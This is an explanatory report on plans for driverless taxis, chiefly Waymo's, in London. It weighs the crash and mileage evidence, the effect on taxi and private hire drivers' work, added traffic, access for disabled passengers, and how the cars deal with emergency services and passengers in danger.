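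One death would raise the required distance to about 990 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing the original distance without a death, and even one 80% safer would have only a 55% chance.

The simple calculation is slightly unfair to Waymo in one respect. When two vehicles collide and one person dies, national statistics count one death, but both vehicles were in a fatal crash. If an average of 1.5 vehicles are involved per death, the comparable rate for human drivers is 7.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles. The required distance then falls to about 420 million miles, which 300 cars would still need 26 years to drive.

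Assessing safety from injuries takes much less time because they are much more common. The table uses the same formula for a fleet of 300 cars, but without the adjustment for two-vehicle crashes.

| Outcome | Rate in ordinary traffic, per billion miles | Miles needed with none | Time for 300 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (Great Britain) | 4.8 | 625 million | 39 years |
| Deaths and serious injuries (London) | about 190 | 16 million | 1 year |
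| All casualties (London) | about 1,250 | 2.4 million | 8 weeks |

A fleet can cause some injuries and still be shown to be safer than ordinary traffic. In a year, 300 cars would drive about 16 million miles, and ordinary traffic would produce about 20 casualties over that distance. If Waymo's cars had four, their long-run average could plausibly be as high as about nine, which is still less than half the figure for ordinary traffic. A year's service could therefore be enough to detect a large reduction in injuries, provided the comparison used the same districts and allowed for injuries that nobody reports to the police.

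Insurance claims could provide evidence even sooner. Swiss Re and Waymo found a clear difference in American property damage claims after 3.8 million miles. A fleet of 300 cars would cover that distance in about three months, while a pilot of 40 cars would need nearly two years. Injury claims take longer to settle, so the early figures would mostly cover property damage.

Neither measure can replace the count of deaths. A system might avoid nearly all common low-speed crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as misjudging a motorcycle at night. But waiting 39 years for an answer would be unreasonable, and regulators don't require such a wait for other vehicles. They have to judge from injuries, simulation and evidence from elsewhere.

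### Does the American record carry over?

The American fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, so it takes about three years to cover 625 million miles. Whether Waymo can show within a few years that its cars are no more deadly than British drivers therefore depends largely on how far evidence from American driving applies to London.

Waymo argues that its experience in other cities counts for a lot in London. In April it said its preparations in London ensure that its system "safely generalises to new environments". Panigrahi says the company's AI models improve as the data become more varied, so each new city helps the system everywhere. Much of driving does carry over. Cyclists look and move much the same in Los Angeles and Lambeth, so a car that can stop for them in one place should be able to stop for them in the other.

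Panigrahi also said that some things do not carry over from one city to another, such as the exact sound of sirens and the meaning of a flashing light. The failure to recognise closure signs in Phoenix shows that a system with a good overall record can still get a local detail badly wrong.

O'Malley thinks the doubts about London are mostly misplaced. He points out that central San Francisco is also dense and full of pedestrians and cyclists, and that Wayve's cars have already shown that software can drive in London. Both points are fair, though completing a journey reveals little about how often the software would crash. He overstates the safety of robotaxis when he writes that "nobody is dying or getting hurt". Waymo's own figures included 183 injury crashes by the end of June, regardless of who was at fault.

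San Francisco is probably the best American guide to London, but the evidence there is also the most disputed. Waymo's figure for the reduction in crashes there is 90%, while IIHS found 35%. The case for London is strong if the true reduction is near Waymo's figure, but if it is closer to the IIHS figure, the cars may be doing less well in the kind of traffic most common in London.

Several people who know London's roads are cautious about applying the American results there, though they don't dismiss them. Nick Reed, a transport consultant and member of the Department for Transport's science advisory council, told the London Assembly's transport committee in June that American cities were seeing 80% to 90% fewer crashes, but that London was so different that "you have to be careful about comparisons". Steve McNamara, who leads the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, called London a "mish-mash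 of medieval villages". His members have a stake in the answer, but the street plan is not in dispute. Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning* quotes an adviser named Brennan, who asked how the cars would deal with cyclists weaving through queues in Westminster. He still thought the cars were likely to be safer than human drivers, because people sometimes drink or look at their phones when driving.

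In its October report, the London Assembly committee said operators had made "bold safety claims" based on American studies, and it remained unconvinced that the results would translate to London's complex roads. It drew on evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who questioned the operators' claims and had run San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there.

Tumlin's evidence deserves weight because he managed the streets where the cars operated. In 2023 his agency urged California's regulators to let the fleets grow in steps and to collect better data on cars that stopped in traffic. The power cut in December 2025 showed that this concern was sensible. But he left the agency at the end of 2024, and most of Waymo's driverless miles have come since then. His experience is stronger evidence about disruption, and about what companies leave out of their reports, than about the current injury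 rate.

Before Waymo gave evidence in June, the London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) noted that sceptics also argue that comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers are misleading and that the cars haven't driven far enough. It cited Carnegie Mellon University work for the second point, but that work dates from November 2022, when Waymo had driven a small fraction of its present mileage. The mileage objection no longer holds for injuries in American cities, but it still holds for deaths there and for all safety outcomes in London.

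### What Waymo would have to publish

At a committee hearing on 9 June, experts discussed the need for companies to be open about safety data and compared this with aviation accident investigations, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The aviation industry learns from near misses as well as crashes, and it has independent investigators. Britain should also have independent investigators for self-driving cars once the rest of the AV Act takes effect.

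To settle the disagreement over London, an operator would have to publish at least:

- its monthly mileage in London, split between driving by hand, software with a safety driver, and driverless operation, with the type of road, the district and the time of day
- every collision, however minor, with the speed, the injuries and whether the software was on in the previous 30 seconds
- every takeover that simulation suggests prevented a collision, and the method used to decide
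- traffic offences and near misses per mile, including any driving on the wrong side of the road
- insurance claims, alongside claims against human drivers in the same postal districts
- the dates of major software changes, so that outsiders can see whether the record improved or got worse afterwards.

Some of this data is commercially sensitive, and video of collisions can identify people. An independent body could check the raw records and publish the totals, which would also address the objection that companies write their own crash descriptions.

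The operator and its critics should also agree on the benchmark for human drivers before the service opens. Otherwise a good result would probably lead to the same argument that followed the San Francisco figures. TfL is well placed to insist on this, because it holds London's collision records and an operator needs its consent to start.

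## What would driverless taxis mean for London's drivers?

A first fleet of a few dozen robotaxis would hardly affect London's roughly 127,000 licensed taxi and private hire drivers. A fleet of 3,000 could take around a tenth of their trips. Private hire drivers have more to lose than black-cab drivers, because a robotaxi does much the same job as an Uber. In four American cities with robotaxis, Uber and Lyft drivers' hourly pay fell in the year to July 2025, but nobody has shown how much of the fall the robotaxis caused.

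### Who the drivers are

London had 111,263 licensed private hire drivers on 26 July 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (2026). It had 15,938 black-cab drivers on 3 May, almost 9,000 fewer than ten years earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from TfL (2025).

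| | March 2020 | January 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-cab drivers | 22,409 | 16,919 | 15,938 (3 May) |
| Private hire drivers | 111,590 | 107,884 | 111,263 (26 July) |
| Private hire vehicles | 95,955 | 96,241 | 93,884 (26 July) |

The minicab count is well below the 130,000 that TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, mentioned to the Assembly in March. His figure is closer to the total number of taxi and minicab drivers.

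Private hire numbers can change quickly. There were 105,607 drivers on 3 May, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL private hire driver numbers show signs of STABILISING* (2026), which is almost 5,700 more than 12 weeks earlier. The black-cab trade has been shrinking for years, for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. Many drivers are near retirement, and a new electric cab can cost more than £70,000, according to DM News' *The Knowledge vs. The Economy*. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026), a paper for the London Assembly, cites a forecast that the last black cab will be gone by 2045. The trade would end at roughly that time if it kept losing 900 drivers a year, but some drivers might stay longer once they had fewer rivals.

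Earnings are harder to measure, because TfL's weekly figures only cover licences. Oxford researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers in 2025. They found that average hourly income, before costs and after inflation, had fallen from more than £22 to about £19 since Uber changed its pricing in 2023. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. The IWGB, a union that represents private hire drivers, says in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that drivers often make less than the minimum wage after costs.

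Uber has guaranteed its drivers at least the minimum wage since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they are workers. The guarantee applies from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. If robotaxis take some of the bookings, drivers will spend more time waiting between trips, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Many drivers are also pushed towards an expensive car loan or lease, because since 2023 TfL has required newly licensed private hire vehicles to be able to run without emissions. There is no reliable total for what drivers owe. Most private hire drivers come from ethnic minorities, whereas most black-cab drivers are white, so automation would affect London's ethnic groups unevenly.

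### Why private hire is more exposed

A black-cab driver has to pass the Knowledge, a set of exams on the streets within six miles of Charing Cross that usually takes several years. In return, only black cabs can pick up passengers who hail them in the street or wait at a rank. TfL sets their fares, and every cab can carry a wheelchair.

Waymo's passengers will book by app, so its cars won't compete directly for people who hail cabs on the street. The London Assembly found that none of the driverless cars on trial can take a wheelchair. But black cabs get some of their work through apps too, and a visitor who already has Waymo's app from San Francisco may never look for a cab.

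Private hire drivers have no such protection. Uber's customers ask for a ride, not a particular driver, and Uber decides which car to send. In September, Uber added 12 of Wayve's cars to an app with 45,000 other drivers, Kersley reported. Once such cars can run without a licensed driver, Uber could send them to the easiest or most profitable trips and leave drivers with the rest.

### What the trades, companies and ministers say

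In June 2025, a spokesperson for the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black-cab drivers, said there was "no chance" of driverless cabs encroaching on the trade, because passengers enjoy talking to a driver and feel safer with one, according to Lewis. The opposition in the Assembly's survey supports this view to some extent, but 29% of Londoners said they would be likely to use a driverless service, and losing even a fraction of those customers would hurt drivers.

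The association is more worried about money. It and the taxi app Freenow have warned that promised support for drivers hasn't arrived, according to GB News' *London's iconic black cab industry could be 'on brink of collapse'*. Freenow has an interest on both sides, since it sells black-cab rides and plans to run robotaxis with Baidu.

Private hire unions are split between bargaining over driverless taxis and resisting them. GMB, which has had a recognition agreement with Uber since 2021, wants DfT and TfL to start planning for drivers' retraining and redeployment before driverless services begin. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, organiser Matthew Wright added that disabled passengers often rely on drivers for help and reassurance.

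IWGB wants Khan to refuse driverless cars altogether. It argues that companies are already planning for drivers to lose their jobs, and cites Uber's reported commitment to invest £10 billion in the technology. Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* reports that the App Drivers & Couriers Union asked Andy Burnham to halt the trials as soon as he became prime minister, warning that tens of thousands of jobs could be lost. Newham Citizen reported that drivers repeatedly interrupted an Assembly hearing on 24 June while the companies were giving evidence.

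Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that the company would have more human drivers and couriers for the next five to seven years, but that job losses would become a real issue in 10 to 15 years. On that timeline, a London driver who takes out a five-year car loan might repay it before then, but one who expects to drive until retirement has more reason to worry.

Waymo has no British taxi drivers of its own, so its cars would take work from other companies' drivers. The trade body techUK argues that self-driving cars will work alongside human drivers in a mixed network and create jobs in manufacturing, fleet maintenance and AI. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, called the vehicles "a transformative opportunity", according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

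### Where the 38,000 jobs come from

Ministers support that claim with their estimate of 38,000 jobs and £42 billion by 2035. The estimate comes from a forecast they published in January 2021. Researchers at Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, produced the forecast and assumed that about 40% of new cars sold in Britain in 2035 would be able to drive themselves.

The £42 billion was the value of the market for those vehicles and their technology. That is £1.1 million for each of the 38,000 jobs, many times what a worker normally adds to the economy in a year, so the £42 billion is better understood as sales than as extra national income. The jobs were in developing and making the vehicles, and that figure did not subtract work that drivers might lose.

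EconoTimes linked the government's jobs forecast to the pilot scheme. This greatly overstates the pilots' importance, because the forecast depended mainly on people buying self-driving cars. London could have thousands of robotaxis and gain few of these jobs if the cars and software came from abroad. The forecast also predates today's robotaxi services, so it is a weak guide to how Waymo would affect employment in London.

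### What happened to drivers in American cities

The most useful figures come from Gridwise, an American company that collects data from drivers who use its earnings app. Between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, but rose by 1% in markets without robotaxis, The Rideshare Guy reported. Some experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had dropped by 30% to 40%, but the average fall in hourly pay there was 5.3%, according to The Urban Legend's *Waymo, Uber and the new job market on the road* (2026).

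Drivers also got less work per hour. Gridwise (2026) compared five robotaxi markets, including Atlanta, with the US overall. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in those markets made 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationally. If everything else had been equal, robotaxis would account for about half of the decline in those markets.

San Francisco and Austin have their own economies, tourist seasons and numbers of new drivers, and any of these can change how long a driver waits. Subtracting the national trend removes only changes shared across the country, so these local differences could still affect the comparison.

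Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in the spring of 2026 than two years earlier. The typical fare stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' typical fee fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have cut their share to keep drivers from leaving, which would mean that competition from Waymo cost the platforms more than it cost the drivers who stayed. Drivers could also have earned more by working longer hours. And if struggling drivers quit, those who remained would look better off even though drivers as a whole had lost income.

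The differences between cities don't show whether robotaxis caused fee rates to fall. Rates fell by 46% in San Francisco, where Waymo had its largest fleet in January, and by 29% in Atlanta, but by only 3% in Los Angeles, which had 700 of its cars. If robotaxis were the main cause, Los Angeles should have seen a much bigger fall. Gridwise accepts that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on the market.

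There is even less evidence from China. A taxi company in Wuhan complained in 2024 that Baidu's robotaxis were taking its drivers' work, but a competitor's complaint doesn't show how much work they lost.

Castro, Gao and Martin used 1.1 million lunchtime trips in New York from January 2020 to simulate how drivers would respond as the number of driverless cars grew, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They warned that service could get sharply worse unless platforms balanced drivers' pay and opportunities against profit. If too many drivers leave, there may not be enough cars when demand is high. This is a possible outcome that depends on the researchers' assumptions about how drivers would behave.

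London could produce better evidence than any of this by confining a pilot to a few boroughs. Researchers could then compare drivers' trips and waiting times inside and outside the area, before and after the pilot began. TfL would need data from Uber and its rivals, ideally from months before the first driverless ride.

### How much work a London fleet could take

In June, Waymo's 3,871 American cars made at least half a million trips a week, or about 18 trips per car per day. London's slow traffic might reduce that rate. London had roughly 400,000 taxi and private hire trips a day before the pandemic, according to TfL statistics. The number could be higher today, so the table also shows the result for 600,000.

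| Fleet | Trips per day | Share of 600,000 | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cars | 720 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 300 cars | 5,400 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 cars | 54,000 | 9% | 14% |

Drivers would lose fewer trips than this if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home. But the losses would be concentrated where the cars operated. If 300 cars worked only in an area with a tenth of London's trips, they could take 9% to 14% of the trips there.

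Across London, 300 robotaxis would affect drivers less than the recent growth in driver numbers. The number of private hire drivers rose by more than 5% in 12 weeks, so unless demand also grew, each driver's average share of the work fell by about that much. TaxiPoint says drivers already report longer waits between bookings.

If a full-time driver makes 12 trips a shift, five days a week, one robotaxi does the work of about two full-time drivers. The driver makes 60 trips a week, while a robotaxi at Waymo's American rate makes about 126. At that ratio, 3,000 robotaxis would do the work of 6,000 full-time drivers. More people than that would lose income, because many drivers work part-time. Sergio Avedian, who writes about driving for Uber and Lyft, gave The Urban Legend a higher estimate of three or four drivers per robotaxi, because a robotaxi can work 22 hours a day. That is 154 hours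 a week, or nearly four 40-hour weeks, but a taxi isn't equally busy at 6 pm and 4 am.

A robotaxi fleet also creates some jobs. The cars need people to clean, charge, repair and recover them. If each car takes an hour of this work a day, which is a guess, the fleet needs about one full-time worker for every five cars. Waymo had 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February, and keeping those posts filled day and night would take roughly 350 people, or one for every nine cars. Together, the two kinds of work would create about one job for every three cars, or one for every two if each car took two hours of work a day instead of one. Most of the remote jobs might be outside Britain.

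A fleet of 3,000 cars might create about 1,000 jobs while doing the work of 6,000 full-time drivers. Engineers and managers would add to the jobs created, and drivers would lose less than 6,000 people's work because some of the fleet's trips would never have gone to them. Even together, these two effects are unlikely to make up the difference.

### Proposals for a fair transition

The Assembly's transport committee heard from private hire drivers who were desperately worried about their livelihoods. In its October report, the committee asked TfL to seek a fair transition, with funding, and called for plans that include retraining and redeployment. BusinessLDN (2026), a business group that wants robotaxis to succeed, told the inquiry that companies could help with skills and workforce planning.

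Mayor Sadiq Khan said the independent AI and Jobs Taskforce, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, was considering private hire drivers, TaxiPoint reported. According to Noble, an Assembly member had pressed for the taskforce to examine jobs like these and draw up a safeguarding plan.

IWGB thinks it is too early to settle for retraining, because TfL can still refuse consent. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, takes a position between the two unions. She wants more protection for livelihoods but also told GMB London that politicians "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs".

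Paying for retraining would also be difficult. TfL says it has provided more than £50 million to the black-cab trade, largely to retire older vehicles, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL signals review of new financial support options for London taxi trade*. The same amount split among all private hire drivers would be about £450 each, which wouldn't pay for much retraining. The companies could contribute, but TfL can't attach conditions to permits, so it would have to negotiate any contribution before it consents.

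It would also be hard to decide who qualifies for help. When a factory closes, its workers lose their jobs on a particular day, but a private hire driver would wait longer for each booking, and nobody could tell whether robotaxis or new drivers had caused the delay. Requiring proof would therefore exclude most of the people the scheme was meant to help. If it were open to every driver, much of the money would go to drivers who were leaving the trade anyway.

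The industry couldn't find new jobs for all its drivers either, if a fleet creates one job for every six it replaces. Most drivers who left would need work outside it, and a depot job with fixed shifts may not suit someone who chose driving because they could set their own hours.

In the London Assembly's *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry* (2025), the committee had already asked for a limit on private hire vehicles. With fewer new drivers, existing ones would have more work, and fewer people would need retraining later. But a limit would also shut out people who need the work now, years before robotaxis are likely to displace drivers.

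## How would driverless taxis affect traffic, disabled passengers and emergency services?

Driverless taxis would probably add to London's traffic, because they would drive many miles empty and some of their passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus or Tube. Blind people could travel without a driver refusing their guide dog, but none of the cars on trial in London can carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair. In San Francisco, robotaxis have blocked fire crews and ambulances. The London Assembly's transport committee has not heard a convincing plan for helping passengers who fall ill or are threatened.

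### More miles on the road

How much traffic a robotaxi adds depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled and how far it drives empty between trips. Even a robotaxi trip that replaces a private car trip can add traffic, because the robotaxi also has to drive to the passenger and then on to its next booking or a depot.

If a share *e* of a fleet's miles is empty, and each occupied car carries *p* passengers, then:

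street miles per passenger mile = 1 ÷ ((1 − *e*) × *p*)

A taxi that carries one passenger at a time and runs empty for a quarter of its miles drives 1.33 miles for each mile the passenger travels, or two miles if half its miles are empty. The table applies this calculation to a three-mile journey, assuming that buses and trains would have run anyway and that 40% of a minicab's miles are empty.

| What the robotaxi replaces | Miles driven before | Robotaxi miles, half empty | Robotaxi miles, a quarter empty |
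|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, cycling, bus or Tube | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| One person's own car | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| One minicab trip | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Two people driving separately, who now share | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If driverless taxis carry no passengers for a quarter of the miles they drive, they reduce traffic when they replace minicabs or when strangers share the car, but not when they replace a person driving alone in their own car. If they are empty for half their miles, they don't reduce traffic in any of these cases.

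Waymo's cars carry no passengers for close to half of their miles in California, according to Hubbard's analysis of the company's filings. The share is a little lower for human ride-hailing drivers. California's air regulator estimated that 38.5% of ride-hailing miles in the state were empty in 2018. *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (Henao and Marshall, 2019) put the figure at 40.8% in Denver, where Henao collected data by driving for Uber and Lyft. After allowing for how passengers would otherwise have travelled, Henao and Marshall estimated that ride-hailing had produced about 84% more driving than there would have been without it.

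These comparisons are rough, because a robotaxi's trips for cleaning and charging count as empty miles, while a human driver's journey home may not. Even so, they give little support to the claim in Waymo's "Vision for London" that managing its cars centrally can mean fewer empty miles than traditional providers. The document gives no figure. Waymo's share of empty miles could fall as it gains customers, because the next passenger would usually be closer.

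### Would Waymo's passengers leave the car or the bus?

Waymo says it can help the Mayor meet his targets for less traffic and more walking, cycling and public transport. It cites San Francisco, where 59% of its riders report using public transport alongside Waymo and 36% feel that Waymo has helped them rely less on a personal car.

The 59% could include someone who commutes by train and takes a Waymo home from the pub on Saturday instead of a bus, so the first figure does not show that Waymo takes people to the train. The second is more useful, because people who give up a car may walk and use public transport more for all their journeys. But it measures what riders feel rather than how far they drive, and Waymo does not say how many of its trips would otherwise have been on foot or by bus. Waymo is also developing rewards for using public transport and a planner that combines it with robotaxi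 rides.

Several witnesses doubted that the cars would help meet the Mayor's targets. Thomas Ableman, a former TfL director, warned the committee that the cars could increase delays and congestion (CILT, *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*, 2026). Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign argued that they should replace unnecessary car journeys or work as shared shuttles in outer London (Open Council Network). Caroline Russell, now the committee's chair, had told the government that, without strong regulation, she expected most of the vehicles to be taxis rather than buses that add public transport capacity (Russell, *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*).

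Freenow told the committee that robotaxis could fill gaps when demand is highest. That would help passengers who can't find a cab, but taxi demand often peaks when the roads are busiest.

The pilots would be too small to affect London's total traffic. Wayve expects to use "dozens, not hundreds" of cars at this stage, Wright reported. If 40 cars each drove about 150 miles a day, as Waymo's American cars do, they would cover 6,000 miles a day, compared with the roughly 55 million that Londoners and their visitors drive. A fleet of 3,000 would add about 0.8% to traffic, before subtracting the car and minicab trips it replaced. Most of the added traffic would probably be in inner London, where a small increase can block a junction that is already slow.

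Cars can also cause congestion by stopping. Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing critic of driverless cars, describes in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) cycling past a test car stuck in a single-lane, one-way street. He writes that it seemed unable to work out whether a car that was parking was in its way. A one-minute stop in front of a bus carrying 40 people would delay them by a combined 40 minutes, which mileage figures would not capture.

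A driverless car that waits for a clear gap in the crowds outside Holborn station could wait a long time, with a queue behind it. Wolmar also predicts that a cautious car will never get through, which is too strong given how many trips Waymo completes in central San Francisco.

### What the congestion charge would do

The congestion charge is a daily fee for driving in central London at busy times. Since January 2026 it has been £18, or £13.50 for an electric car whose owner pays automatically. Black cabs are exempt, and minicabs pay unless they can carry a wheelchair. A Waymo with an APS permit would not be a black cab or a licensed minicab, so under the current rules it would pay like any other electric car.

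The £13.50 charge would barely affect the fare, because spread over 18 trips it comes to 75p a trip. It is also the same whether a car drives one mile in the zone or a hundred, so after the first mile it gives Waymo no reason to avoid empty driving there. A charge for each empty mile would discourage empty driving directly, and the mileage data that the committee wants companies to share would make such a charge possible.

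### Wheelchair users

Black cabs have a wheelchair ramp that the driver can put down, but Waymo's Jaguar has no ramp or driver. Passengers who have to stay in their wheelchair could not use it, and those who can move onto a car seat and fold their wheelchair would have to load the chair without a driver's help.

In some American cities, Waymo's app can send a wheelchair-accessible vehicle with a human driver. Waymo has not promised this for London. This autumn it announced that ten British charities and other organisations, including Transport for All, Scope and Guide Dogs, would advise it on accessibility. It also listed the accessibility features its service already has. The list includes front seats that move to make room for a mobility device, but no ramp and nothing to secure an occupied wheelchair.

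Removing the driver would also affect disabled people who don't use wheelchairs. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, said many disabled people rely on drivers to help them find the taxi safely, carry luggage or use a ramp. She compared the loss of drivers with changes on the railways, where help has become harder to get as operators have cut staff (Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*).

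In evidence to the committee, Navi Sunnia of Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers asked for automatic ramps, securing points for mobility aids and handholds within reach. They also wanted companies and officials to involve disabled people in design, testing and policy from the start. The committee heard in June that TfL and disability groups had had little contact on the subject.

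An automatic ramp can't fasten a wheelchair to the floor, as a driver can. It also needs a clear stretch of pavement, which a driver can look for with the passenger's needs in mind. A company could send an assistant with the car, but it would then be paying someone to travel in it, the cost that driverless cars are meant to remove.

TfL has asked the government for rules that support access for everyone, including blind and partially sighted people, and that protect "current accessible modes", according to TaxiPoint's *TfL insists autonomous vehicle rules must protect blind and partially sighted passengers*. The second request could matter more to wheelchair users, who can use black cabs but not robotaxis. If robotaxis take enough work from black cabs to speed up the trade's decline, wheelchair users could lose that service.

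A different concern for disabled people outside the car is that it may not recognise them correctly. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer whose work deals with disability, told Giles that driverless systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. A car that did this might overestimate the person's speed, or predict that they would keep to the road when they were heading for a dropped kerb. Wilk was speaking about the technology in general, and Waymo's published crash figures don't count wheelchair users separately, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars make this mistake. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told the committee that developers' training data needed to represent the whole population, and that regulators knew some systems might detect certain groups less well than others.

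### Blind passengers and guide dogs

The case for driverless taxis is much stronger for blind people. Taxi and minicab drivers commit an offence if they refuse an assistance dog without a medical exemption. Even so, Waymo says about 60% of British guide-dog owners report refusals by traditional ride-hailing services. Gaunt worries about losing drivers' help, but called an end to the risk of refusal "an exciting prospect".

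American passengers with guide dogs also face refusals and harassment by drivers, which can't happen in a car with no driver. In 2021 an arbitrator ordered Uber to pay $1.1 million to Lisa Irving, a blind woman in the San Francisco Bay Area, because drivers had refused to take her and her guide dog, or had harassed her about the dog, on 14 occasions.

Robin Spinks, who is blind and leads inclusive design at the Royal National Institute of Blind People, tried a Waymo in Atlanta. Waymo, which published his story to promote its London launch, says he had always dreamed of travelling independently in a vehicle. The institute has since joined Waymo's advisory network, so Spinks is not a neutral source, but he is still better placed than most people to judge whether a blind passenger can use the service alone.

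Finding the car is the hardest part, because there is no driver to call out or walk over. Waymo's app works with screen readers, gives directions such as "300 feet to your right", and can make the car play a tune or sound its horn. For deaf passengers, a screen on the roof shows their initials. During the trip, the car can describe what it is doing, such as giving way to a pedestrian.

Blind passengers may still have to walk to or from the car. The app warns passengers if the car will stop more than three minutes' walk away, and lets them choose a longer ride to avoid crossing a road. A taxi driver can often stop at the door, whereas three minutes along an unfamiliar pavement, past scaffolding and parked e-bikes, could be the most dangerous part of a blind person's journey.

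Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University in Indiana, asked what would guarantee that driverless taxis accepted guide dogs. Waymo says passengers can bring them without giving notice, and a permit condition could require every operator to allow the same. Williams also objects more broadly to what they call the "disability diversion", in which companies answer any criticism of the technology by saying it will rescue disabled people, who have mostly asked for accessible public transport. But Williams accepts that some people would still need a taxi to reach the station, and has seen drivers turn away passengers who could fold their own wheelchairs.

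The government has set up an accessibility panel to advise it, and permit holders will have to report on how they serve disabled passengers. Neither measure requires companies to offer any cars with ramps, but TfL could make offering them a condition of its consent.

### Getting a robotaxi out of the way

Emergency crews need other vehicles to let them pass, keep out of the scene and move when told to, and robotaxis have failed to do all three. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance and fire engines during the San Francisco power cut, and a robotaxi tried to pass a police traffic break in November.

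Adam Wood, a retired San Francisco firefighter, told California senators in March that robotaxis had blocked fire hoses, and that one had driven into an active shooting scene and shut down. Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that witnesses asked for a way to override the cars and for rules on staffing. Cruise also ran robotaxis in San Francisco until late 2023, so some of the older incidents may not have involved Waymo.

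Driverless cars in America have also come to a standstill because someone put a bollard on the bonnet or a passenger left a door open, according to The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026). A human driver would get out and fix either problem in seconds.

A stopped Waymo is hard to push aside because it weighs more than two tonnes and keeps its brakes on. The Jaguars have a steering wheel and pedals, so a firefighter or police officer can drive one away once the self-driving system is off, but they usually need to contact Waymo first. Remote staff can suggest a path for the car to follow, and the company can send someone to collect it.

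All of this takes time and depends on someone answering. Dispatchers in San Francisco spent much of the power cut on hold. California now requires companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and to act within two minutes when officials send an electronic order to keep cars out of an area. Such an order is particularly useful in a large emergency because one message can redirect a whole fleet before any of its cars reach the scene.

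London's streets would make some of these problems worse. In the US, a car can often pull over to let an ambulance through. A London street with parked cars on both sides may have no room for this, so the driver has to carry on to the next gap or reverse. A robotaxi that stopped for the siren would block the ambulance.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, visited Waymo in San Francisco in March. The National reported that he wanted reassurance that Waymo's taxis would get out of the way of vehicles on emergency calls. By October the London Assembly was still hearing evidence of "disjointed interactions" between the cars and the emergency services.

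There is little public evidence of such problems in London so far. A Waymo entered the Harlesden crime scene in April, but the company says a person was driving. Wolmar mentions an incident involving ambulances but doesn't say what happened or whose car it was. All the cars have had someone at the wheel who could move them, so the tests are weak evidence of what an emergency crew would face if the driver's seat were empty.

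After consulting on the permit scheme, the government widened the information it can share with emergency services beyond safety data, which should help crews know how to deal with the cars (Department for Transport). But if each operator in London has its own telephone number and its own way of switching off a car, a fire crew will have to work out whose car is blocking the road before it can ask anyone to move it. A single contact point for all the operators would be quicker.

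### Passengers on their own

A passenger in a driverless taxi can't be attacked or harassed by a driver. Waymo says nearly half of British women report safety concerns when travelling alone after dark. A woman finishing a late shift may well prefer a car with no driver to one driven by a stranger. The government has also promised to act on the findings of a national audit of group-based child sexual exploitation for driverless taxis, as it has for taxis and minicabs.

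The driver is also the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. The Assembly committee said it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion, each of which needs a different response.

A passenger who feels ill can call Waymo's support staff at any hour, but if a passenger loses consciousness, staff might not find out until the car arrives and nobody gets out. Staff sometimes notice a problem sooner, as in December 2025, when a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo said its staff had noticed unusual activity in the car, called her and alerted the emergency services, and the car reached the hospital before they did. This case doesn't show how often staff would notice a passenger who had quietly lost consciousness.

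People outside a driverless taxi can trap it by standing in front of it, because it won't drive into a person. Two men did this in San Francisco in 2024 and demanded a female passenger's phone number. The car stayed where it was until they moved. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or edged forward.

Waymo's remote staff can only suggest a path to a car. Waymo could let them order it to reverse or take another route when a passenger is in danger, but the car may be boxed in. The passenger can get out, but the doors would then no longer protect them from the people outside.

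Coercion is even harder to detect. If a man puts a frightened teenager in a taxi and pays for the ride, a driver may ask her whether she is all right, but camera footage of her sitting in the car would not show that she had been coerced.

Protecting passengers better would require monitoring them more closely. Waymo's cars have cameras inside, but the company has far too few remote staff to watch every trip. Software could detect signs of distress and alert a person. This would catch more emergencies, but the software would also have to analyse every passenger's behaviour, including when they are kissing, crying or talking to their doctor.

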